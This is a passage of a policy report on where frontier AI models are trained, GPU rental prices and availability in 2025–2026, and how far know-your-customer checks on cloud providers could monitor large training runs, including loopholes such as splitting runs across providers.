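| Grok 2 (2024) | 20,000 H100s | Oracle | Yes |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,000 H100s | Meta | No |
| Grok 3 (2025) | Colossus 1 | xAI | No |
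| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Several clusters | Probably Microsoft | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Several TPU clusters | Google | No |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Not disclosed | Probably Amazon or Google | Yes |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI's own chips, probably at Colossus 1 | xAI | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Almost certainly |
| Meituan's trillion-parameter model | 50,000 Chinese chips | Not disclosed | Unknown |

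xAI has been unusually open about its machines. It reported in February 2025, around the release of Grok 3, that it was running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. That is over nine times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 405B. It isn't clear whether any of those jobs was the main training run for Grok 3.

The dates at least rule out Project Rainier's Indiana campus for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, before the first buildings there started running in June. OpenAI could have trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, at Abilene, a Fairwater site or somewhere else. Epoch AI thinks Fairwater Atlanta probably provides training compute for OpenAI, but that doesn't show which models were trained there.

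Not knowing where a model was trained matters less for these two labs than for others, because they rent virtually all their compute. Their models were almost certainly trained on rented chips, whatever the site. Location also matters less for Gemini, which Google trains on its own TPUs. It matters more for SpaceXAI, which has trained on both rented and owned chips, and for Meta as its rented capacity grows.

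Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Epoch AI counts as about 0.75 H100e each, the cluster had about 38,000 H100e. That would be just enough for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

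The ten models are a selection, so the number of rented runs among them means little. A ranking by size is less arbitrary. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's data, lists only three training runs above 10^26 FLOP:

- Grok 4: about 5 × 10^26
- GPT-4.5: about 4 × 10^26
- Grok 3: about 3 × 10^26

xAI trained two of the three on its own chips. By this measure, then, most of the largest runs were in-house. But the list contains only models with public estimates, which favours a company that talks about its hardware and leaves out nearly all the leading models of 2026.

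### Who sets the capability records

Counting the most capable models instead of the largest runs gives nearly the opposite result. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Twenty-six models set a new record on it, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic made 24 of them, and Google made the other two.

| Labs | Share of the five labs' compute, end of 2025 | Records, 2023–2026 |
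|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 48% | 24 |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | 2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI | 26% | 0 |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, so about 92% of the record-setting models were probably trained on rented chips, compared with a rented share of 50% for the labs' compute. The share for models is higher because it excludes compute that didn't produce a leading model. Meta and SpaceXAI had about a quarter of the five labs' compute at the end of 2025, nearly all of it their own, and neither set a record. The 92% figure may be more relevant to a government concerned about whichever model is most capable at the time.

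The count has several weaknesses. It treats successive versions of a model as separate records, even if each is only slightly better than the last and all come from the same large training run. A lab that releases improvements every few weeks therefore collects more records than one that saves them for a single large release. This probably exaggerates the result without reversing it. If every three records by OpenAI and Anthropic counted as one, they would still have eight to Google's two, or 80%.

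However, a count of records leaves out models that narrowly missed one. Google would have only two records even if it had been a close second for most of the period. The share of time each lab spent within a few points of the lead would be a fairer measure.

A more capable model can also come from a smaller training run. On the same list of training runs, GPT-5 took about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a sixth as much as the less capable GPT-4.5. A cloud check that applied only to single runs above 10^26 FLOP would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even though OpenAI rented the chips for both.

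The 92% share would also fall if Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company, took the lead. If its models set the next ten records, the rented share of all records since GPT-4 would be 67%.

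## How much a new customer could rent

Nearly all the largest sites already have tenants. A developer with money but no existing contracts probably couldn't have rented a frontier-scale cluster at short notice in late 2026. Several newcomers have signed contracts for large clusters, but they were well funded, and some will wait a long time for their chips.

### Short-term rental

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers short-term reservations called Capacity Blocks. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* limits each block to 64 servers and each organization to 256 servers on any date. Each server has eight GPUs, so an organization can reserve at most 2,048 GPUs at once this way. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 16 times as many H100s, and a run the size of Grok 4 about 80 times as many. Customers can book up to eight weeks ahead and can't cancel.

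When AWS (2023) introduced Capacity Blocks, the maximum length was 14 days. It is now 182 days, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. In 182 days, 2,048 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of a frontier-scale run.

AWS also offers Blackwell chips in Capacity Blocks. A customer using 2,048 of them with 8-bit arithmetic could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 182 days. A customer who managed to book a second period straight after the first could pass 10^26 FLOP in nine or ten months, if utilisation did not fall.

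Other providers may allow larger rentals. AWS's own network can connect up to 20,000 GPUs in one cluster, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many a new customer could rent.

These limits also don't guarantee that any chips are available. In early 2026, every type of GPU was sold out for on-demand rental, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Even 64 GPUs of the H100's generation were hard to find, and half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

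SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it knows the market well but benefits from interest in it. Other reports support its account, though. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that companies that lease and resell computing capacity were finding it harder to get enough, and that some had started buying chips instead.

### Prices, and what a run would cost

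H100 rental prices fell until late 2025 and then rose. A one-year contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 per GPU-hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The price had reached $2.10 to $2.70 by April 2026, although most people in the industry had expected the much more efficient Blackwells to push it down further. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* puts SemiAnalysis' one-year index at about $2.65 in May.

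That month, Epoch AI reported that GPU-hour prices had risen by about 30% in 2026, and considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Supply was also limited because memory had become so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters, according to SemiAnalysis.

H100 prices seem to have risen little since the spring. EconoTimes reported in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) that an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The available figures don't agree closely, and in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom* (2026), Burch and Margulies put the June price at only about $2.00.

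Prices have risen faster for newer chips than for H100s. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that since January, prices have risen 35% for H100s, 120% for B200s and 160% for H200s, which are H100s with more memory. A B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October, up from $4.55 a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

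The table shows the cost of a 90-day run at several prices per H100-hour. The AWS price comes from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

| Price | Per H100-hour | 32,500 H100s | 162,500 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, October 2025 (midpoint) | $1.70 | $119 million | $597 million |
| Round figure for comparison | $2.00 | $140 million | $702 million |
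| Neocloud transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $192 million | $962 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $248 million | $1.24 billion |
| AWS Capacity Blocks, October 2026 | $5.97 | $419 million | $2.10 billion |

The transaction price is probably the best guide, since it reflects what customers paid. At that price, the smaller run would cost about $190 million and the larger one about $960 million. The AWS row only shows how much more short-term rental can cost, because AWS doesn't sell Capacity Blocks of this size.

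Newer chips wouldn't make the run much cheaper. If a B300 counts as 2.53 H100e, as a GB200 does, its late-November price of $7.19 an hour comes to $2.84 per H100e-hour. None of these sums includes the cost of experiments.

### Long contracts and large deposits

A developer with $190 million might still not find a provider willing to rent it 32,500 H100s for 90 days. Most large neoclouds want a contract of at least a year and prefer two or three, according to SemiAnalysis. Rentals of less than three months often come from leftover capacity.

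AI labs usually get their largest clusters through four- or five-year contracts, most often five, for 50 MW, 100 MW or more. SemiAnalysis equates 50 MW with about 24,000 GB300s, Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. At 2.53 H100e each, even a 50 MW cluster has about 61,000 H100e, almost twice what the 10^26 run needs.

Renting 32,500 H100s at $2.74 an hour costs $780 million for one year and $3.9 billion for five, although a five-year customer could probably negotiate a lower price. Providers typically ask for 25% of the total in advance. For the one-year contract, that deposit is $195 million, about as much as the entire 90-day run would cost.

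The customer might recover some of this by subletting the cluster after the run. SemiAnalysis has heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting them.

Providers also care who the customer is. Under the usual "take-or-pay" contract, the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips. Burch, who works for an investment firm, and Margulies, who works for a compute company, explain that neoclouds mostly borrow to buy their chips. Chips lose value quickly, so lenders rely on the customer's contract as security and check whether the customer can pay. A neocloud can easily get a $100 million equipment loan if its customer is one of the largest US companies, but the loan may stall if the customer is a new startup.

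Large providers can therefore choose the safest customers, and the rest have to pay more at smaller providers. But a small provider often can't borrow money for chips until a customer signs, and many customers won't sign until they have seen the chips installed.

According to SemiAnalysis, AI labs have taken most of the large clusters now under construction and are also renewing contracts for older chips. Some customers have renewed H100 contracts at the price they agreed two or three years earlier, and some have extended them to 2028.

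Buying chips isn't a quick alternative, because it is hard to find somewhere to run them. Burch and Margulies found that new B300 servers took only 8 to 16 weeks to arrive in mid-2026, with 10–20% of the price due in advance. But 32,500 H100e would need about 27 MW of IT power at the GB200's 1,210 H100e per megawatt. Almost every data center in the US and Canada that leases space for customers' servers was full, and utilities were quoting four to seven years for a new grid connection.

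### Networking that can support a large run

A cluster with enough chips may still be unsuitable for training. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so a slow or unreliable network leaves them idle. SemiAnalysis's *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) reviewed 84 providers and recommended only 37. Some of the rest hadn't turned on a basic feature that lets GPUs in different servers exchange data directly. Others had older chips, poor security or nothing available to test.

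Large providers can have networking problems as well. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) cites reports from AWS users that several engineers can need weeks or months to get the network up to full speed. If tuning occupied all 32,500 H100s for three weeks, the rent for that time would be about $45 million. That is tolerable when spread over a rental of several years, but it would add almost a quarter to the cost of a 90-day run.

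Hardware failures are also more expensive in large clusters, because one broken server can stop the whole run. Restarting can take 10 to 15 minutes, and the developer loses the work done since it last saved the model. Nanos and colleagues estimate that for large training jobs, these and other hidden costs make a second-tier provider roughly 5–15% more expensive overall than a better one with the same GPU price. The extra cost probably wouldn't stop a developer that can afford the deposit.

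### Newcomers that found large clusters

In June 2026, Ineffable Intelligence, a young AI lab, chose Google Cloud to supply "one of the largest clusters of A5X", according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. A5X is Google's name for servers built on Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. The number of chips and the price don't seem to be public, so it is unclear whether the cluster is large enough for a frontier-scale run.

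Thinking Machines Lab announced a larger deal in March 2026, under which it plans to deploy at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems with Nvidia, starting in early 2027. Even if the new chips were no more efficient than GB200s, a gigawatt would provide about 1.2 million H100e, 37 times what the smaller run needs. However, the lab has to wait about a year for the first chips, and FutureSearch doubts it can raise enough money for the whole gigawatt. It also isn't clear who would own the hardware, so the deal may not be a rental.

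Reflection AI is better evidence that a smaller developer can rent enough compute for the 10^26 FLOP run. Its reported $150 million a month would rent about 46,000 H100e at the price Google pays SpaceX, enough to finish the run in under 90 days.

A well-funded company doesn't always get a large cluster. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and uses Nebius as a main cloud provider, but by mid-October it hadn't announced a dedicated contract of any stated size, according to FutureSearch. It may not have wanted one yet.

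### The small providers

SemiAnalysis counted 124 providers of rented GPUs in October 2024, 169 in March 2025 and 209 in November 2025. Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing capacity, was tracking more than 200 neoclouds in late 2026, according to The Business Times. Newer entrants include the shoe company Allbirds and a whiskey importer.

Most of these companies have a very small share of the market. The 84 providers that Nanos and colleagues rated account for 95% of it by volume, leaving about 5% for the other 125. SemiAnalysis had expected the 26 providers in its first rating to cover 90%, so adding another 58 raised coverage by only about five percentage points.

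Cloud companies had roughly 8 to 11 million H100e of chips for outside customers at the end of 2025. If the 5% applied to all of that, the 125 smallest providers would have 400,000 to 570,000 H100e in total, or an average of 3,200 to 4,500 each. The real average is probably lower, because the total includes TPUs and Trainium chips, which SemiAnalysis presumably leaves out of its GPU count. Many newcomers use sites with only a few megawatts of power. A 2 MW site can run about 1,400 H100s, or about 2,400 H100e of GB200s.

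### Could an unknown developer go unnoticed?

To get 32,500 H100e from these small providers, a developer would have to rent the entire fleets of at least seven to ten average ones, although most capacity is taken. It would also have to make the separate clusters work together. Renting from a large provider would be technically easier, but the provider and its lenders would want to know who was paying. A run the size of Grok 4 would need about five times as much compute, which the developer probably could not get without at least one large provider knowing about it.

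These commercial checks mainly test whether the customer can pay. A little-known company with a rich backer could pass them without explaining what it planned to train, and the provider wouldn't necessarily tell a government.

The owner of the chips may not know the final user either. Some larger neoclouds resell smaller companies' capacity under their own names, as Burch and Margulies describe. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, brokers such as Ornn also find short-term capacity for startups.

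A slow run just above 10^26 FLOP would be easier to miss. Renting the 2,048 Blackwells in the AWS example for nine or ten months would cost roughly $100–110 million at the late-November B300 price, although AWS might charge more. According to Nanos and colleagues, startups valued at over $1 billion now commonly have thousands of GPUs, so a customer of this size wouldn't stand out much.

The shortage makes all of this harder, but it may not last. In late 2025, on-demand H100s were available for $2.20 to $3.00 an hour, and providers were competing for customers.

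New US restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips have already freed some capacity. Liquid Compute's chief executive told The Business Times in November 2026 that Asian data centers that had expected Chinese customers were looking for American ones instead. He didn't say how many chips they had to offer, but the B300 price had fallen by 7% since the end of October.

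## How much of frontier training a check on cloud providers could reach

A check on cloud providers that covered only their outside customers would have reached about half of the five frontier labs' compute at the end of 2025. Extending it to the chips that Google and SpaceX use themselves would have raised that to about 85%, and the rest was Meta's own compute. Catching a lab that breaks the rules would also depend on what providers can see and whether they would report a customer that pays them billions of dollars.

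### What the proposals require

Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on the rules that make banks identify their customers. Above a set amount of compute, a US provider would have to check the customer's registration, its directors, and anyone who controls it or owns at least 25%. It would also have to ask what the compute was for and report customers that matched a government "high-risk" profile, such as a company with no clear source of funding. The provider would need a licence to supply that much compute to anyone on the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations under export restrictions.

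Heim and colleagues would give providers a larger role. In one of their examples, developers must notify the government before a large training run, and the provider withholds the chips until the developer proves it has done so. Providers could also compare a developer's reports with its actual usage, and cut off developers that lack a required licence. The scheme would cover American developers as well as foreign ones, since a dangerous model could come from either.

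The two proposals differ most on in-house compute. Egan and Heim think the government would probably need a new executive order to cover it, while Heim and colleagues include it from the start. Heim and colleagues also want closer supervision, such as inspections and whistleblower schemes, for companies that use their own chips, because a provider has little reason to report a developer that belongs to the same company.

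Heim and colleagues use Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 as their case study. It required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations. In early 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules to implement it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his own 2021 order, which called for identity checks on cloud customers to combat malicious cyber activity, remained in place.

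### Choosing a threshold

Both proposals set a threshold based on total operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider would warn customers at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. Customers who reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access.

Heim and Egan soon accepted a higher threshold. Their December 2023 submission to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations because it excluded existing models but would capture the next generation. Only the earlier, lower threshold would have covered GPT-5.

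A threshold on a customer's total use also needs a time limit. At 40% utilisation, a company with 2,000 H100s performs 10^26 FLOP in about four years, even if it never trains a large model. It would pass the GPT-4 level in less than ten months. In 2023, Egan and Heim reasonably expected most customers to be far below or far above the threshold. But many startups now have thousands of GPUs, so the lower threshold would cover many companies that aren't training frontier models. Counting only the compute used in, say, the past 90 days would exclude most of them.

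Regulators would also have to specify how to convert chips into operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need around 60,000 H100s, assuming 34% utilisation. The formula used earlier in this report gives about 38,000 at that utilisation. A provider using the larger number could overlook a customer that a provider using the smaller one would report.

The executive order separately required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast enough networking, whether or not they rented it out. Reaching that speed takes about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, or 100,000 at 16-bit. Since 32,500 H100s are enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could have trained a frontier-scale model on a cluster too small to report. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold was too high to capture every such cluster,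 but still consider it useful for finding the main companies.

### What a provider can see

Providers know a lot about how customers use their chips but normally can't see what the customers are computing. The table summarises Heim and colleagues' findings, which draw on interviews with six providers and on published privacy policies.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
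|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, but the work slows down |
| How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers | Partly, but the work slows down |
| Code, training data, model settings | Normally not | Already hidden |

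The second row is enough to calculate the largest training run a customer could have carried out. For a small customer, that maximum may be low enough to rule out a frontier-scale run. It is of little use for a frontier lab, whose chips could complete such a run quickly. If each H100e performed like an H100 at 40% utilisation, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in under two days. To tell whether a lab had carried out a run that large, a provider would have to know how the lab divided its chips between training, experiments and serving users.

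Power use and network traffic can help cloud providers identify frontier training. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with the chips communicating in regular patterns and exchanging little traffic with the internet. In published tests, software trained on this kind of data distinguished AI jobs using ten different model designs with 95% accuracy.

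That result probably overstates how well the method would work in a commercial data center. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small number of hardware setups, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider would misclassify 50 jobs in every 1,000, and some of those mistakes could lead to a false report to the government.

The patterns also change as training methods change. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of the computing is therefore the same as in serving users, so it may be harder to recognise as training.

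Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing and checking their answers against the technical data. If a customer says it is running a chatbot but its chips exchange data like a training cluster, it would have to explain why. This seems more practical than expecting software to identify every job correctly.

Checking the model or its training data would require additional technical methods. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected mode that hides code and data from the cloud provider and can produce a proof of what the chip ran. A developer might one day use this mode to prove that it ran a safety test without revealing the model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that such methods had not yet been validated for real use.

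### Coverage of the labs' compute

To estimate the coverage of a cloud check, we calculated the percentages in the table from the figures for each lab's compute at the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's documentation and launch announcement. Each row adds one company's own compute to the row above.

| What the rule covers | Million H100e covered | Share of the five labs' compute | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
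| Outside customers only | 3.1 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Also Google's own use | 4.7 | 76% | 68–83% |
| Also SpaceX's own use | 5.2 | 85% | 77–91% |
| Also Meta's own use | 6.1 | 100% | – |

The 50% is the rented share calculated earlier. Counting Google's own use adds DeepMind's compute, and counting SpaceX's own use adds the two Colossus sites. Meta owned the remaining 0.9 million H100e, or 15%, and used it for its AI lab.

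The ranges in the middle two rows were calculated as if the errors in the labs' estimates were independent. Once the rule covers Google, most of the uncertainty comes from Meta. The third rule would cover 77% if Meta's lab used 1.64 million H100e, the top of its interval, and 91% if it used the amount at the bottom.

The table lists SpaceX as a provider because it now rents out chips, though it didn't at the end of 2025. A rule for "companies that sell cloud capacity" would therefore have left out Colossus until the May 2026 contract with Anthropic. The same rule would leave out Meta's chips today but include them if Meta started selling compute, even if nothing changed at Meta's lab.

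The narrow rule is the most sensitive to changes in the market. If Anthropic had already been renting Colossus 1 at the end of 2025, the first row would have been about 55% and the second about 81%. The third would have stayed at 85%, because it covers Colossus whoever uses it. The wording of the rule matters at least as much as who rents from whom. The widest rule in the table covers twice as much as the narrowest, while the rented share probably rose by only a few percentage points during 2025.

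Even if a rule covers in-house use, a company might avoid it through its corporate structure. It could put its cloud business in one subsidiary and its AI lab's chips in another, then argue that the subsidiary holding the lab's chips isn't a provider. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat related companies as one or apply to anyone who controls enough chips. The second approach would also settle whether the rule covers chips that a finance company owns and leases directly to a lab, as in Anthropic's recent deals.

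The narrow rule would also have missed several well-known training runs, including those for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Providers with a stake in their customers

Some providers have invested in the labs they supply or get much of their revenue from them. Heim and colleagues warn that close ties between a provider and a lab create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both companies gain when the lab makes faster progress.

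The danger is smaller if the provider only has to report facts from its bills. A false report of how many chips Anthropic rents would have to agree with both Anthropic's accounts and the provider's, and auditors check those. Labs also increasingly rent from several companies, so a government could compare a lab's own total with the sum of what its suppliers report. It is much harder to check a provider's judgement that a customer's behaviour doesn't look suspicious.

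Refusing service is harder still, because the provider would lose money each time. The government could decide when to refuse service, leaving the provider only to carry out the decision. Heim and colleagues also suggest licensing providers, so that a company that helped a customer evade the rules could lose its right to operate.

These methods work less well for in-house compute, which has no outside customer and no bill. Satellite images and power data can show roughly how much computing capacity Google or Meta has, but not how much of it is training a new model. The third rule covers 85%, but for about 35 percentage points of that, Google or SpaceX would be reporting on itself. An independent check would have to come from inspectors or whistleblowers.

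A lab that has to describe its training plans to a cloud provider such as Google or Microsoft is giving information to a competitor. This is a good reason to limit what providers collect and to have labs send the sensitive details directly to the government.

### Resellers

If providers had to identify only their direct customers, Oracle could have complied under the early plan for Abilene without mentioning OpenAI.

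Egan and Heim would have providers investigate anyone who sublets the compute from a customer. The rules the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would also have applied to foreign companies that resell US cloud services. In a long chain of resellers, it may be simplest to make each company identify its own customer to the government, which could then connect the records. Otherwise the owner of the chips has to investigate companies it has no contract with.

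However, the owner may still be able to tell from power use and network traffic that tens of thousands of its chips are working on one job, and it can then ask the reseller whose job it is. A cluster split among many small customers would produce a different pattern.

Shell companies are a harder problem, and they have caused trouble for the US agency that enforces the banking rules. But that agency deals with a huge number of bank customers, whereas very few cloud customers need 32,500 H100s at once. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators could check some of these customers directly instead of relying on the provider's paperwork.

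### Dividing a run between providers

A developer could stay under the threshold by using several providers. Bank customers similarly split large sums into smaller ones when US banks had to report cash transactions over $10,000.

Heim and colleagues think it would be difficult to stay below a compute threshold by splitting the training of the most advanced models across providers, because each new generation tends to need about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten providers, and few providers have enough chips. For example, if the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need more than ten providers to keep each part below it.

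This argument is weaker for runs only slightly over the threshold, since two providers would be enough for a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also depends on developers always needing much more compute to train a better model, and GPT-5 is a counterexample because it took less compute than GPT-4.5.

A developer could also split the run over time, training for 45 days with one provider, then copying the unfinished model to another and training for 45 more. This avoids the need for a very fast network between the two companies' data centers. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, each provider would see only 5 × 10^25. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to look at the rate of use as well as the total. In this example, each provider would have a customer using 32,500 H100s, which is easy to notice even halfway through the run.

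Providers could also compare customer lists. Competition law may limit what they can share, but Heim and Egan suggest two ways around this. Providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Or each provider could report only to the government, which would add up the figures. The second seems better suited to frontier labs, since they already use several providers for ordinary business reasons and have no need to hide it.

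### Buying chips to avoid the check

A strict check on rented chips could give labs another reason to buy their own, though how strong a reason would depend on the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic are already well known, so proving their identity would be a small burden. They would be much more concerned about a rule that let the government stop their training runs.

Buying the chips isn't especially expensive compared with renting them for several years. Epoch AI estimates that GB200 servers with networking cost less than $50,000 per GPU. At that price, enough GB200s to provide 32,500 H100e would cost at most about $640 million. That is more than three times the estimated rent for a 90-day run, but less than the $780 million cost of a one-year H100 contract. Replacing OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 would have cost up to $34 billion, or about 17 months of its cloud spending at the time.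 These purchase costs exclude buildings, power and staff.

The bigger obstacle to leaving the cloud is finding somewhere to put the chips. Existing data centers are full and new grid connections take years, so most labs couldn't leave quickly to avoid a new rule. xAI showed that a developer can move faster when it got Colossus 1 running the year after its founding. But capital spending on the site in 2024 was about $6 billion, according to Epoch AI, and only a few developers could afford that.

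The most direct way to remove the incentive to buy chips is to cover owned chips as well, as Heim and colleagues propose. Buying chips would then no longer let a lab avoid the check. It would still give the lab some independence, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody outside the lab can easily switch off the lab's own data center. With a register of chip sales, which Heim and colleagues also suggest, the government would at least know who had bought enough hardware for a large training run.

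### Chips beyond the reach of US providers

A US cloud check would not cover chips that Chinese companies run in China. These chips made up about 7–13% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, based on the official total plus Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 to 1.6 million smuggled H100 equivalents.

Even the low estimate of smuggled chips is more than nine times the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. But nobody seems to know how many of them are in one place, and smuggling rings probably deliver to many buyers.

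The evidence on smuggling also shows the limits of relying on providers. Most smuggled chips seem to go through companies that assemble servers or through smaller Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia. If that is true, someone would have had to count the hardware to discover the missing chips, because checking Megaspeed's customers would not have revealed them.

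Chinese developers also rent US chips outside China, and a check could cover those rentals, depending on who owns the data center. A US rule could easily apply to ByteDance's contract with Oracle, but it would be harder to apply to a foreign cloud company. For a site such as DayOne's in Malaysia, it isn't publicly clear which company owns the chips.

Heim and Egan argued in 2023 against a blanket ban on Chinese customers using US clouds, although a ban would be simpler, because they thought it would push those customers towards Chinese chips or less regulated countries. While the customers rent from a US company, the US can see how much compute they use and can cut them off later. It can do neither with a chip that has been exported. The argument is less persuasive if the danger is the models these customers train in the meantime.

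Other countries could adopt similar checks. Heim and colleagues discuss giving countries access to advanced chips only if they do, which the US and its allies could attempt because they control most of the supply chain. Heim and colleagues also warn that this could damage the US chip industry and would work only while China's own chips remained behind.

### Known labs and unknown developers

Identity checks add almost nothing for the five frontier labs, because every government already knows who they are. A cloud check is useful mainly for independently verifying what these labs report. If a law requires OpenAI to report its large training runs, its providers' records can show whether it had enough chips for a run it didn't report. It is therefore very important that the check cover in-house compute, because otherwise the government would have no such records for DeepMind and very few for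 Meta.

The percentages in the table are close to irrelevant to finding an unknown developer. A newcomer can't train on the chips DeepMind uses, so covering those chips doesn't help find it. Finding it depends on whether the rule applies to every provider it could rent from, including resellers and small companies, and on how low the threshold is. A rule that covers only outside customers could therefore work well against an unknown developer while missing half of the known labs' compute.

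An unknown developer is most likely to escape the check if it trains slowly, as in the earlier example of 2,048 Blackwells. A 90-day limit on what counts towards the threshold would spare ordinary companies, but it would also exempt this developer. Heim and Egan recommend collecting figures on smaller customers every six months, broken down by region. Those figures could reveal a sudden increase in one country, but probably not a single slow run.

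Enforcement would also need government staff who can understand the reports and act on them. Egan and Heim propose a new unit in the Commerce Department for this work. The agency that enforces the banking rules had a budget of $229 million for 2024, but a cloud check would involve far fewer companies.

The banking rules also show that a legal duty can achieve little without enforcement. US banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators didn't enforce this, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid it.
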